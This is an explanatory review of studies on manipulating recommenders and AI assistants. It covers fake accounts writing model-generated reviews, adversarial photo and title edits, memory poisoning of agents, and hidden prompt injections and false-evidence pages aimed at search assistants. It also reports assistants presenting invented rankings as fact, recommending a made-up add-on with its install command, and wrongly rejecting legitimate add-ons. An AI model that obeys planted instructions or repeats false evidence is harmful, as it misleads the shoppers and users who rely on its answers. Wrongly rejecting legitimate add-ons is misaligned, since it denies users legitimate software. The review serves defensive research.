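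Mao and colleagues tested the IndirectAD attack offline on Amazon data for books and for arts and crafts, on Steam games, and on MovieLens-1M. The attacker had half of each dataset, while the recommender trained on all of it. On the books data, the target audience was a cluster of users with similar tastes. Ten fake accounts, equal to 0.1% of the users in the attacker's half, raised the target item's top-20 hit ratio from zero to 1.14% in a matrix-factorisation recommender. They achieved 0.76% against each of two neural recommenders that the attacker had never modelled. An earlier fake-profile attack scored zero on two of the three recommenders. With five accounts, IndirectAD scored between 0.10% and 0.48%.

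Those percentages appear to represent very few people. The hit ratios in this comparison are all multiples of 0.0952%, the share that one person makes up in a group of 1,050. Some of the paper's other results for clustered users do not fit that pattern, so the group size is only an inference. If it is right, ten accounts put the book on the lists of eight to twelve people, and five accounts put it on the lists of one to five.

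IndirectAD's advantage over the older attack is also less certain than it looks from the zeros. In another experiment on the books data, with randomly chosen target users, the older attack scored 0.31% with ten accounts, against 0.74% for IndirectAD. With five accounts, the scores were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference smaller than the reported variation in IndirectAD's score. An earlier table in the same paper lists the older attack's score as zero in what appear to be the same conditions.

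The MovieLens results are weaker still. With one fake account, equal to 0.05% of the users, the matrix-factorisation model's hit ratio rose from 5.8% to 6.2%. But the hit ratio without any attack was 5.4% in one run and 5.8% in another, so a rise of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

These doubts weaken the headline numbers more than they weaken the idea of a detour. Even a cruder way of choosing the trigger, based on how highly the target audience already ranked it, gave 0.53% on the books data with ten accounts. Mao and colleagues did not test a live platform, and they warn that using few accounts does not remove the cost of registering them, the need to behave plausibly over time, or the risk of detection.

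### Fake accounts that write reviews

A fake five-star rating looks more natural with a review to justify it, and some recommenders now use reviews to infer what people like about an item. RAGAN, an attack from the retrieval-augmented study, adds model-written reviews to fake ratings.

RAGAN starts from the profiles of real users who rated items similar to the target but not the target itself. A neural network learns the patterns in their ratings and generates fake profiles with similar patterns. Each fake profile gives the target the maximum rating and rates a normal number of other items as filler. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then writes a review for every rating. To keep the reviews specific, the attack gives Gemini product details and genuine reviews of similar-looking items with the same star rating. It also varies the reviewer's apparent personality. A surrogate recommender that uses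 review text estimates how far the profiles would promote the target, while a second model classifies profiles as real or fake. The generator learns from both.

The tests used two small sets of Amazon reviews and a sample from Yelp. By default, fake accounts numbered 3% of the users, or about 43 for the 1,429 buyers in the musical instruments dataset. The table shows the target's top-10 hit ratio on that dataset for three recommenders that use only ratings.

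| Attack | Matrix factorisation | Neural collaborative filtering | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Bandwagon | 29.7% | 15.1% | 7.2% |
| Earlier attack with reviews | 55.3% | 33.8% | 18.6% |
| RAGAN | 63.1% | 42.1% | 25.7% |

The comparison omits the hit ratio without an attack, so it shows which attack was strongest but not how much any of them added. For recommenders that use reviews, the study reports a hit ratio of zero before the attack. Fake accounts equal to 0.5% of the users, or about seven accounts, raised it to 33% in a model the attacker had not seen. RAGAN lost relatively little effectiveness when the attacker knew only half of the interactions. Against matrix factorisation, its hit ratio fell from 63.1% to 57.8%.

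Better reviews help even against recommenders that don't use review text, but only indirectly, through the surrogate, whose feedback shapes the fake ratings. The study's tests support this explanation, because the feedback mattered more than the example reviews. Removing the example reviews lowered the hit ratio against matrix factorisation from 63.1% to 55.8%, while removing the surrogate's feedback lowered it to 46.7%.

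The fake profiles also overlapped with real ones in the study's plots, and their reviews were more fluent than those of the earlier attack. These results show that the fake profiles resemble real ones when measured with the attacker's own models, which is weaker evidence than a test against an independent detector.

### An agent that poisons its own feed

Attackers can use fake accounts to plant false evidence of what people like. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) instead induce the victim to supply that evidence. Their victim is a language-model agent that runs someone's social media account, reading the feed and liking posts on that person's behalf. The attacker only has to publish posts, because the agent's own likes then provide the false evidence.

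They ran the attack in OASIS, a simulated social network, using a simplified version of its recommender. The software turns the user's biography and each post into vectors and measures how well they match. It then favours posts that resemble those the agent liked recently:

score = match with biography × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

The 100 highest-scoring posts become candidates, and the agent sees ten of them at random.

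The attacker prepares a chain of posts in five stages. Stage 1 closely matches the victim's biography, so the recommender shows it without any help. Each later stage matches the biography less well but resembles the stage before it. Suppose a normal post needs a match of 0.80 to become a candidate. A stage 4 post with a match of 0.73 falls short at first. But once the agent has liked several stage 3 posts, the stage 4 post might have a similarity of 0.95 to them, giving it a score of 0.73 × 1.95 = 1.42. The normal post, with a similarity of 0.62 to the same likes, scores 0.80 × 1.62 = 1.30 and ranks lower.

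Xing and colleagues also derive a limit, because the bonus can at most double a post's score. In their model, for a final-stage post with match m to compete against a normal post at the threshold s, 2m must be at least s(1 + sm), which means m must be at least s ÷ (2 − s²). With a threshold of 0.80, a post with a match below about 0.59 could not hold a place in the feed, however many similar posts the agent had liked.

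The experiment used 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones for each victim, over 400 rounds of browsing. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, acted as the victims. On average, stage 5 posts first filled half the visible feed between rounds 179 and 247, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates even though their match would normally have been too low, and the agents liked between 32 and 57 of those. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can act on a user's accounts, showed a similar pattern.

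An ordinary rate of likes was enough to start the loop that filled a model's feed with planted posts. Xing and colleagues wrote these posts to exploit known biases of language models, for example by adding a hint of expertise or popularity. GPT-5.4 liked 7% to 11% of them, compared with 6% of ordinary posts. DeepSeek V4 Pro liked about 12% of both kinds, and its feed still filled with planted posts.

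Several features of the simulation favour the attacker. Planted posts made up about a tenth of the pool, and a real platform would have far more genuine posts competing for the top 100 places. The simulation ignored how recent a post was and what other users thought of it. It also removed each post the agent had liked, so the best-matching ordinary posts gradually ran out, which probably made room for posts from later stages. The chain may matter less than the theory predicts, because the final-stage posts reached 40 of the 50 users when planted alone and all 50 when the attackers added the earlier stages.

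The main experiment measured exposure and likes, but not whether the agent went on to believe, repeat or buy anything. The attacker must also know the victim's biography and prepare a separate chain for each person, so the method is better suited to a chosen individual than to a mass audience.

### How many accounts are enough?

| Attack | Fake accounts used | Attacker's knowledge | Tried on a live platform? |
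|---|---|---|---|
| Fake co-visits, 2017 | Possibly none, if the site counts anonymous visits | The public lists of related items | Yes |
| Attack on deep recommenders, 2021 | About 300, with 6,040 real users | 30% of the ratings in the weaker test | No |
| IndirectAD, 2025 | 5 or 10, with 21,965 real users of the books data | Half the users' data | No |
| RAGAN, 2025 | About 7 to 43, with 1,429 real users of the instruments data | Half or all of the interactions, and public product details | No |
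| The Like Trap, 2026 | Any number, since the simulated score ignored who posted | The victim's biography | No |

X's feed lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so an attacker using the Like Trap would probably have to spread the 200 posts over several accounts.

Papers usually report fake accounts as a share of all users, but that share explains the results poorly. In the retrieval-augmented study's comparison, the 2021 attack used 3% fake accounts and gave the target a hit ratio of 25% in a neural recommender for musical instruments. In its own paper, the same attack had achieved a hit ratio of about 1% on MovieLens-1M with 5% fake accounts. The two tests used different recommenders and very different data. The average instrument had about 11 genuine reviews, so 43 fake ones nearly quintupled its total. The average film had more than 200 ratings and competed in a catalogue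 almost four times as large.

The amount of genuine evidence about the target may therefore be a better guide to an attack's effect than the size of the platform. Suppose a kettle has three real ratings averaging three stars. Ten fake five-star ratings raise its average to 4.5, however many customers the shop has. If the kettle has 50,000 real ratings with the same average, 500 fake ones raise it only to 3.02. Personalised recommenders do more than average ratings, and a segment attack can concentrate its effect on a small audience. But the arithmetic suggests that new and obscure items are much easier to promote than the percentages imply.

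An attacker does not have to operate every account. Nguyen and colleagues describe companies that pay people a small fee per fraudulent rating, and they state that Amazon and eBay face such attacks daily. Limiting registrations per device does little to stop a hundred real customers from each posting one dishonest review.

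## How can a seller's own images and text change the ranking?

A seller who edits a listing needs no fake accounts, and if the recommender processes the listing's content when it ranks, the edit can take effect without retraining. Researchers have tested this simple case and hybrids in which attackers post edited text and images through accounts they control.

### Small changes to a photo

Researchers call the numbers that an image-aware recommender extracts from a product photo the photo's features. Anyone with a copy of the neural network that produces them, and of the scoring formula, can calculate the gradient, here the score's sensitivity to each colour value in the photo. The attacker then moves every colour value by the same small amount, ε, upwards where the sensitivity is positive and downwards where it is negative:

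altered photo = original photo + ε × sign(gradient)

The expected gain is ε times the sum of the sensitivities' absolute values. If three colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, have sensitivities of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.0005 per level, changing them by +2, −2 and +2 levels adds 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.007 to the score. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Even if their average absolute sensitivity is one millionth per level, moving each by two levels, a change few shoppers would notice, adds about 0.3, half the original gap between Ana's two films.

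The calculation assumes that the network's output changes linearly with the colour values, which holds only for very small changes. Attackers therefore usually take many tiny steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and bring any colour value that has moved too far back within ε of the original.

Targeted attacks on visual recommenders appeared in 2020, when Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra altered photos from a rarely recommended category, such as socks, so that the network classified them as an often recommended one, such as running shoes. Liu and Larson's *Adversarial Item Promotion* (2021) examines recommenders that rely on photos to rank new items. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks from that paper. INSA raises the target item's predicted score across all users' vectors, which normally only an insider could obtain. EXPA moves the photo's features closer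 to those of a "hook", an item that the recommender already shows often. An attacker using EXPA needs the image network and the hook's photo, which is public.

Many recommenders use image networks that anyone can download. A common choice is CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same vector space so software can measure how well they match. A seller who guesses the right network can make fine changes to a photo on their own computer before uploading it. Platforms resize and compress uploads, however, which may undo some of these changes. Training the network on altered images is another possible countermeasure.

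### When the listing is part of the prompt

An LLM-based recommender reads a product's title in the same prompt as its rivals' titles, so it can compare them. The title can also appear in the purchase history of anyone who has bought the item. Wang and colleagues consider LLM-based recommenders especially vulnerable to edited descriptions.

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues increased items' exposure by rewriting the items' text at the time of ranking, without interfering with the model's training. In *Poison-RAG* (2025), Nazary, Deldjoo and Di Noia altered the tags and descriptions that a recommender retrieves before a language model makes its choice, and found popular films easier to manipulate than obscure ones. Genuine ratings dilute fake ones, but an edited description replaces the old one no matter how many people have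 bought the product.

Text edits range from one stray letter to a new title. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* compares several of these edits on Amazon beauty products, targeting five of the least popular items. The researchers retrained the recommender on the altered titles, first without fake accounts, then with fake accounts equal to 2% of users. The table shows the top-10 hit ratio, with an eyebrow pencil as the example.

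| Edit | Change to the pencil's title | Text alone | With fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" | 0.0105% | – |
| Misspelling | A stray letter in "Eyebrow" | 0.0199% | 0.0318% |
| Punctuation | Two question marks after "Eyebrow" | 0.0159% | 0.0159% |
| Synonym | "color" in place of the brand name | 0.0079% | 0.0080% |
| Word chosen by a language model | "color" in place of "Eyebrow" | 0.0119% | 0.0079% |
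| Whole title (PUDA) | Reordered, with "Long-Wearing" and "0.04 oz" added | Not reported | 0.0405% |

The whole-title attack, PUDA, used roughly 800 fake accounts and nearly quadrupled the hit ratio, but among the dataset's 40,226 users that is a rise from about four people to about 16. The edits without fake accounts reached between three and eight people. Differences this small are weak evidence that misspellings work better than synonyms.

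Some of PUDA's lead in the table comes from its fake accounts and not from the title. Those accounts followed purchase sequences chosen with the help of a substitute model, while the accounts in the other rows had purchase histories filled at random. When the researchers gave the chosen sequences to a misspelling attack and a synonym attack, both improved.

On the book site Goodreads, PUDA put no target into any user's top ten. Its top-50 hit ratio was 0.0657%, or about four of 6,031 users. Adding punctuation to the titles gave the same ratio without any fake accounts. On the games platform Steam, PUDA raised the top-50 hit ratio from 0.0843% to 0.1635%, or from about 25 users to 49.

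### Working without the platform's prompt

PUDA's more original contribution is a way to imitate a recommender whose instructions are secret. The attacker gives GPT-4o public purchase histories and asks what instruction could have led from each history to the next purchase. The attacker then tests the suggested instructions on a substitute recommender, keeps the best one, combines it with the runner-up, randomly changes the strongest candidates, and repeats the process until the best score stops improving.

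The substitute also needs training data. The attacker swaps or deletes some items in the visible histories, gets the real recommender's suggestions for each altered history, and uses these suggestions as extra training examples. After training, the attacker can query the substitute without limit and without the platform seeing the queries.

GPT-4o then rewrites the target's title using the typical words, structure and tone that it identifies in the titles of popular items and of less popular items that the substitute nevertheless recommends often. The new title must keep the product's name and stay close to the old one. For beauty products, the two titles must have a similarity in meaning of at least 0.9 and a word overlap of at least 0.7. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both titles.

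The eyebrow pencil's new title seems to break the second limit. The old and new titles share five words out of about 12, an overlap of roughly 0.4. The method allows this because, after a set number of failed attempts, it accepts the best title found so far. The new title also adds claims about how long the pencil wears and how much it contains. Both may be true, but neither similarity score measures whether they are.

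The PUDA paper criticises earlier rewriting attacks, including the one from 2024, for often distorting what a product is, which makes the edits easy for users or moderators to spot. "Long-Wearing" does look more natural on a pencil than two question marks, but the paper's own evidence on this point comes from software that measures similarity, which cannot show whether shoppers would notice anything odd.

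### Changing picture and text together

Some newer recommenders use a language model that takes in both the photo and the text. If a seller alters only one, the other may keep the ranking from changing. Guan and colleagues designed the VenomRec attack to move both in the same direction.

In VenomRec, the attacker first collects popular items in the target item's category from bestseller lists and averages their combined picture-and-text vectors. They then use a public model to find which parts of the target's photo and which words in its text most affect its vector. Next, they change the photo slightly, look for replacement words that fit the altered photo and bring the vector closer to the average, and repeat the process. They choose each photo change by trying a few and keeping the most effective one, so the method does not need the gradient.

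The attacker plants the result before the recommender's next round of training, through accounts that post reviews and pictures. In the main tests these made up 0.1% of users, or about 39 accounts on the clothing dataset. The target items came from the least active fifth of the catalogue, and none appeared in any top-20 list beforehand. Adding one part of the attack at a time gave these top-20 hit ratios for clothing:

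- Planted purchases alone: 27%
- With an altered photo: 42%
- With separately altered text as well: 56%
- With photo and text adjusted to each other: 72%

The last step supports the idea that coordination matters. But more than a third of the final effect was present before any text or images were changed, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to what a seller could achieve with a listing alone. The attack was also weaker when it promoted several items, and the hit ratio fell to 13% with five targets.

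It is also unclear how closely the altered photos resemble ones a seller could upload. VenomRec adjusts the features that the network has extracted from a picture, and a seller would still have to make a photo with exactly those features. Guan and colleagues describe the visual difference as low, citing FID scores of 37 to 43, where zero means no difference. They don't say at what score people would start to notice.

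### A better listing, or an attack?

A second attack by the same research group is much closer to ordinary selling. *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a seller who can edit one listing, has no fake accounts and never queries the recommender. A recommender that reads pictures and text has to compress them before comparing candidates, and some details get lost. C3H looks for a detail that is likely to survive this compression and that both the picture and the text support.

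It takes phrases from the description that match the photo and gives each two scores:

survival = 1 − (1 − prominence in the text) × (1 − prominence in the photo)

agreement = weight for position in the text × match with the photo

Suppose a kettle's listing has only two such phrases, with invented values. "Brushed steel" is in the title, which has a weight of 1. With prominences of 0.6 and 0.5, its survival score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Its match with the photo is 0.3, so its agreement score is also 0.3, and the product of the two scores is 0.24. "Cordless base" is in the body of the text, which has a weight of 0.5. With prominences of 0.7 and 0.1, its survival score is 0.73. A match of 0.2 gives it an agreement score of 0.1, and the product is 0.073. C3H would build the listing around the brushed steel. (For listings with four or more phrases, it multiplies the phrases' ranks on the two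 scores instead.)

C3H then moves the chosen phrase to the front of the text and deletes filler and negative words. It either leaves the photo alone, crops it, or adjusts its light and contrast. C3H adds no words, so it cannot invent a feature, but its deletions can still mislead. For example, a listing that describes the kettle as slow to boil could lose the word "slow".

The tests used VIP5, a recommender that combines a small language model with image features. On a collection of short videos, the C3H attack raised the top-20 hit ratio from zero to 27%, while the best of 15 other attacks reached about 20%. On beauty products, C3H reached 3% or 6%, depending on the prompt, close to twice the result of the best other attack.

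The video result looks more dramatic than it is because it is compared with zero. Guan and colleagues chose targets that the recommender did not already show prominently, so almost any change could only help them. All 15 rival methods, from misspellings to altered pixels, scored between 15% and 20%, as did C3H when it picked its phrase at random. Choosing the right phrase therefore adds about ten percentage points, measured on nine videos. Guan and colleagues accept that this does not prove their explanation of how the recommender works.

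The recommender predicted users' next choices about as well as before, so a platform that monitors only overall accuracy would notice nothing wrong. Three filters for unusual content changed the hit ratio by less than half a percentage point. They had little to detect, because cropping a photo and putting the main selling point first are standard advice for online sellers. There is no agreement on which inputs count as honest, so it is unclear whether C3H counts as manipulation. C3H also deletes drawbacks from the text, which seems more objectionable than reordering the words.

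### Recommender agents that remember

Some experimental recommenders use a language-model agent to represent each user, and sometimes each item. The agents keep memories in plain language. After a user's agent considers an item, the system compares the agent's choice with what the person actually did and rewrites the memories to account for the difference. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this step collaborative reflection. The step lets an item's description influence later recommendations, including those for people who never saw the item.

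*DrunkAgent* (2025) attacks the memory of a single item's agent. Text planted in the item's description promotes the item and interferes with later updates to that memory, so real interactions do not correct the false impression.

VirusCascade is an attack that uses text designed to spread between agents. The attacker studies which preferences popular items appeal to, then rewrites the target item's description so that an agent can easily attribute a purchase to those preferences. A few accounts that the attacker controls also interact with the target and with items connected to many users. If the false explanation enters a memory, other agents can read it there and adapt it. Across four datasets, the attack's average top-20 hit ratio was 38%, compared with 20% for the strongest rival attack.

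Before building the attack, Hao and colleagues tested whether a planted idea would last. They gave one artificial user a memory with four rare phrases, let that user take part in one round, and then removed it. The other 100 users were real profiles from a dataset of music purchases. Among those whose memory picked up at least one phrase, about 80% still had one in each later round. In a run without the artificial user, the same phrases appeared only 2% of the time. The result for the last round is weak evidence because, on average, only two users had picked up a phrase early enough to be followed that long.

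Users further from the artificial one in the network of shared items were also less likely to adopt the planted claim. Among the closest users, 34% adopted it, compared with 26% one step further out and 7% beyond that. Hao and colleagues wrote directly into a user's memory, which a real attacker could not do. The figures therefore describe what happens after a false idea has got in, not how easily a product description could introduce one.

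Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied a similar system with 100 users and film data. Planted content spread quickly at first and then levelled off. It generally spread further when each agent considered more items per turn, or when the same users shared a smaller catalogue, though the pattern was less regular in users' memories than in items'. Hu and colleagues also note that reflection can remove some of the planted content. This is consistent with the 80% figure, which counts only users who had already absorbed a phrase.

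The attackers in Hu and colleagues' study controlled a quarter of all user and item agents and could replace those agents' instructions, which is far more power than a dishonest seller would have. Hu and colleagues also measured how many memories contained the planted content, which does not necessarily change what users see at the top of a list.

### What carries over to other recommenders

A seller who prepares an attack on a public model needs it to work on a different one. C3H had some advantage in its main tests, because it judged how well phrases matched a photo with the same version of CLIP that supplied VIP5's image features. In a harder test, Guan and colleagues gave the edited listings, unchanged, to Qwen2-VL-2B, which uses a different image network and language model. The top-20 hit ratio on the video data fell from 27% to 12% with a prompt that contained no examples, and to 5%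 with a prompt that contained some. C3H still beat all the rival attacks in four of six comparisons, while attacks that altered pixels did better in the other two.

PUDA's attack transferred between more similar models. The substitute was a Llama model with one billion parameters, and the real recommender was a model from the same family with three billion. This result doesn't show whether the attack would work against a model from another company.

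VenomRec reported the strongest transfer to other models. Against DiffMM, a recommender built without a language model, its top-20 hit ratio was between 63% and 90% on three Amazon datasets. Against a larger version of VIP5, it reached 96% for toys. But an old attack that only inserted the toy at random points in users' histories reached 95% in the same test, so the larger model was evidently easy to influence on this dataset, regardless of what the attacker did with images and text. On clothing, the same change of model cut VenomRec's result from 72% to 49%.

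These hit ratios also depend on how many items are ranked. The C3H tests start from a list of candidates that already includes the target. If such a list has 100 items, a random order would put the target in the top 20 for a fifth of users, which is about what most of the rival attacks achieved on the video data. The VenomRec tests probably used short lists too, because even without an attack, VIP5 put the next item of clothing a person bought in its top 20 for 34% of users. That would be remarkably good if it were choosing from all 23,033 items. On a large platform, an edited listing would first have to get past the fast model that picks the candidates.

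The models tested are mostly small and several years behind those in current products. VIP5's language model dates from 2020, and Qwen2-VL-2B has two billion parameters. Greater size doesn't guarantee resistance. In Hu and colleagues' tests, planted content spread among agents running on a 235-billion-parameter model. But nobody has shown that C3H or PUDA can change a listing's rank on a live platform, and Guan and colleagues list this among the limits of their work.

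A real seller can change a title or photo, search for the product to see where it appears, and try again the next day. The C3H tests rule out this advantage. Many honest sellers already work this way, and it requires no substitute model.

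## How do planted web pages steer AI assistants?

A false page planted on the web can influence an AI assistant only if a search finds it, whereas a product listing is already in a shop's catalogue. Unlike a planted memory, the page must also be found and influence the language model again for every new question.

### Four steps from page to answer

1. A search engine indexes the page, which means that it stores a copy it can search. Germain's hot-dog page got through this step in less than a day. An edit to an old page has no effect until the search engine fetches the page again.
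2. A search returns the page. Assistants usually write their own search queries, so an attacker can't know the exact words in advance.
3. The page survives ranking and shortening. Many systems use a second model, a reranker, to reorder the results and discard all but the top few. Some then trim long pages, or pass on only the snippet that appears under a search result.
4. The text persuades the language model that writes the answer. That model also has the other pages and whatever it learned in training.

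The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

chance of success = indexed × retrieved once indexed × kept once retrieved × persuasive once read

If the four steps of an attack had success rates of 90%, 50%, 60% and 70% (invented figures), the whole attack would succeed 19% of the time. Researchers who gave the same page directly to the language model would measure only the last step and report 70%.

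### From gibberish to instructions

An early experiment tested only that last step. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Meta's open model Llama-2 descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The researchers then added a string of text to that machine's description. In each round, an algorithm replaced one token (a word or part of a word) in the string to make the model more likely to list the ColdBrew Master first. The string was mostly gibberish, but after 100 rounds the machine topped the list. In 200 test runs with the finished string, it usually came first.

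The string's success depended on the order of the products in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled them, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs. For the $89 QuickBrew Express, which usually came second, a string tuned to one order was about as likely to lower its rank as to raise it. Strings tuned on shuffled lists did better. The algorithm also needs the model's internal parameters, which companies generally keep private for commercial assistants.

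Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested plain-language attacks on commercial services. They published 50 pages about invented products on their own website. Some pages contained a prompt injection in tiny white text, which told the assistant to recommend only the product on that page. They asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% of the time with one, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

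In a test with two invented cameras, Bing recommended both every time until one page contained an injection. It then recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the attacker could gain only by making Bing recommend the rival less often.

The instruction could be on a different page from the one it promoted. This worked in at most 25% of attempts on Bing, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks in another test. But in 80% of the successful attempts, Bing's answer did not mention the page that contained the instruction, so a user would have struggled to trace the instruction.

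Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, the add-ons an assistant chooses by reading their descriptions. A manipulated description made GPT-4 or Claude 3 up to 7.2 times as likely to select a plugin as a comparable rival. In some cases the selection rate rose from 0% to more than 90%. Wildly exaggerated claims worked even without an instruction to select the plugin, but ordinary praise was not enough.

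The invented product pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers asked the assistants to look on the website that hosted them. To test a normal search, they put an injection in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly for the laboratory's name. Bing Copilot and Perplexity, another search assistant, both repeated the injected claim that GitHub was the most reliable source about the laboratory. The assistants had to find this page themselves, but few pages compete with it in searches for a single laboratory. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and was adding protections in 2024, so these rates may not apply to its current assistant.

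### When every seller attacks

Nestaas and colleagues argue that such attacks create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The table uses invented numbers to show how many answers out of 100 recommend each of two sellers' kettles. One answer can recommend both.

| | Seller B is honest | Seller B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A: 80, B: 80 | A: 30, B: 90 |
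| Seller A attacks | A: 90, B: 30 | A: 45, B: 45 |

If B is honest, attacking raises A's recommendations from 80 to 90. If B attacks, attacking raises them from 30 to 45. Whatever B does, A gains by attacking, and the same is true of B. But when both attack, each gets 45 recommendations instead of the 80 each would get if both were honest.

Four products competed in the tests on Bing and on Claude 3 Opus through Perplexity. An honest seller always gained by joining the attackers, but all four products lost recommendations when every seller attacked. Claude often refused to recommend anything when it found several injections.

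The loss to sellers depends on the assistant making fewer recommendations. If it always picked one kettle, two equally effective attacks would cancel out, and each seller would lose only what it spent on the attack. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), which tests ways of rewriting web pages to make them more visible in AI answers, found results closer to this second case. The overall gains shrank as more pages adopted the methods, and the paper describes the contest as zero-sum. Shoppers lose in both cases, because the recommendation depends less on which kettle is better.

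### False evidence that gives no orders

A planted page can contain instructions addressed to an AI assistant, or it can merely claim that independent tests rated a kettle the best. A filter that searches for instructions would miss the second kind of text. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using a test platform called SearchGEO. They gave 13 language models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones, making 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

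| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the snippet but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A chain of three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Across all six manipulations, the success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the visible page and the hiding places were identical and only the hidden wording changed. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction succeeded on one question, and the false evidence that replaced it succeeded on eight.

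Agreement between apparently separate sources mattered most. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one of the agreeing pages, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page added almost nothing. An attacker with three small websites may therefore do better than one who repeats a claim three times on the same site.

The most resistant models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini, with an attack success rate of 0.8%, searched less and probably relied more on what it had learned in training.

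Both approaches led to errors in a smaller test about installing add-ons for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. With clean search results, Claude wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. After Chen and colleagues planted three consistent pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a made-up add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. A low attack success rate on product questions did not predict how either model would handle this test.

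An attack that fails to secure a recommendation can still influence the answer. In the citation-chain test, 15% of answers where the attack failed moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. GPT-5.4-mini judged these shifts and was also one of the models tested, though its judgements matched those of a different company's model on a sample.

### Trying again until it works

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) captured the web pages that two Claude models found for four travel and restaurant requests. They then changed one page and returned the whole set to the model. Their program, SIREN, read each answer and revised the page up to 20 times to try to move a real business to first place.

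SIREN succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, but only 12 times on the first attempt. With unedited pages, the chosen business never came first in 160 runs. When Caville and colleagues replayed the successful pages in fresh sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time. The overall success rate of 50% is somewhat inflated because 32 of the trials used techniques that had already done well. In the other 92 trials, which covered all 23 techniques, the rate was 43.5%.

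Plain claims again worked better than instructions. In the visible text of a page, false ranking claims and ready-made lists succeeded in ten of 12 trials, while instructions succeeded in two. In one case, a tour operator wanted Claude Sonnet 5 to recommend it above three rivals. General praise earned it only an honourable mention. It reached first place when the page supplied an invented review ranking and score, similar to the figures the model had cited for the rivals. The model attributed the invented figures to the operator when it ranked the operator second, but presented them as fact once it ranked the operator first.

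The number of attempts may explain much of the difference between these successes and the 0.0% that Chen and colleagues recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the trials covering all 23 techniques, Sonnet 5 never put the business first on the initial attempt, but by the twentieth it had done so in 12 of 46 trials. Chen and colleagues tested each manipulation only once per question. Their questions also concerned subjects such as health and finance, where a model may be more cautious than about restaurants.

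A planted page's success also depends on which model the attacker developed it against. Pages developed against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 put the business first in only 18% to 22% of runs on Sonnet 5. Caville and colleagues could make only one comparison in the other direction, in which pages developed against Sonnet 5 always worked on Haiku.

### Adding a comment to a page that searches already find

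An attacker can add text to a page that already appears in search results instead of trying to get a new page into them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) investigates this attack on deep-research agents, which are assistants that run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. Their searches vary but often return the same Reddit threads and other pages that the public can add to. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

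The researchers attacked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using 176 questions on 11 topics. They simulated the attack without changing any page on the live web. When a real search returned a chosen page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the page's snippet before the agent read it.

The search returned the chosen page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 38% to 51% of reports citing the planted text. That range matches the share of reports that named the product when counting only the runs in which the search returned the page.

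In this study, the researchers only counted the citations of OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and did not attack either system. Public contributions accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations, or 12.1%, but only three of OpenAI's 748. This suggests that Gemini uses more pages that an outsider could alter. The counts do not show whether a planted comment would change either system's recommendations.

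The simulation gave the attacker two advantages. It let the attacker choose the words shown in a search engine's snippet, which someone posting on Reddit cannot do, and the researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own search records. In a harder test, they added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, using three target pages per topic, and 18% to 31% of reports still named the invented product. Neither test measured how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

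Success also depended on the subject. When the search returned the planted text, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, but no more than 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks. The researchers then tested Co-STORM with 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of its reports named a compound that does not exist.

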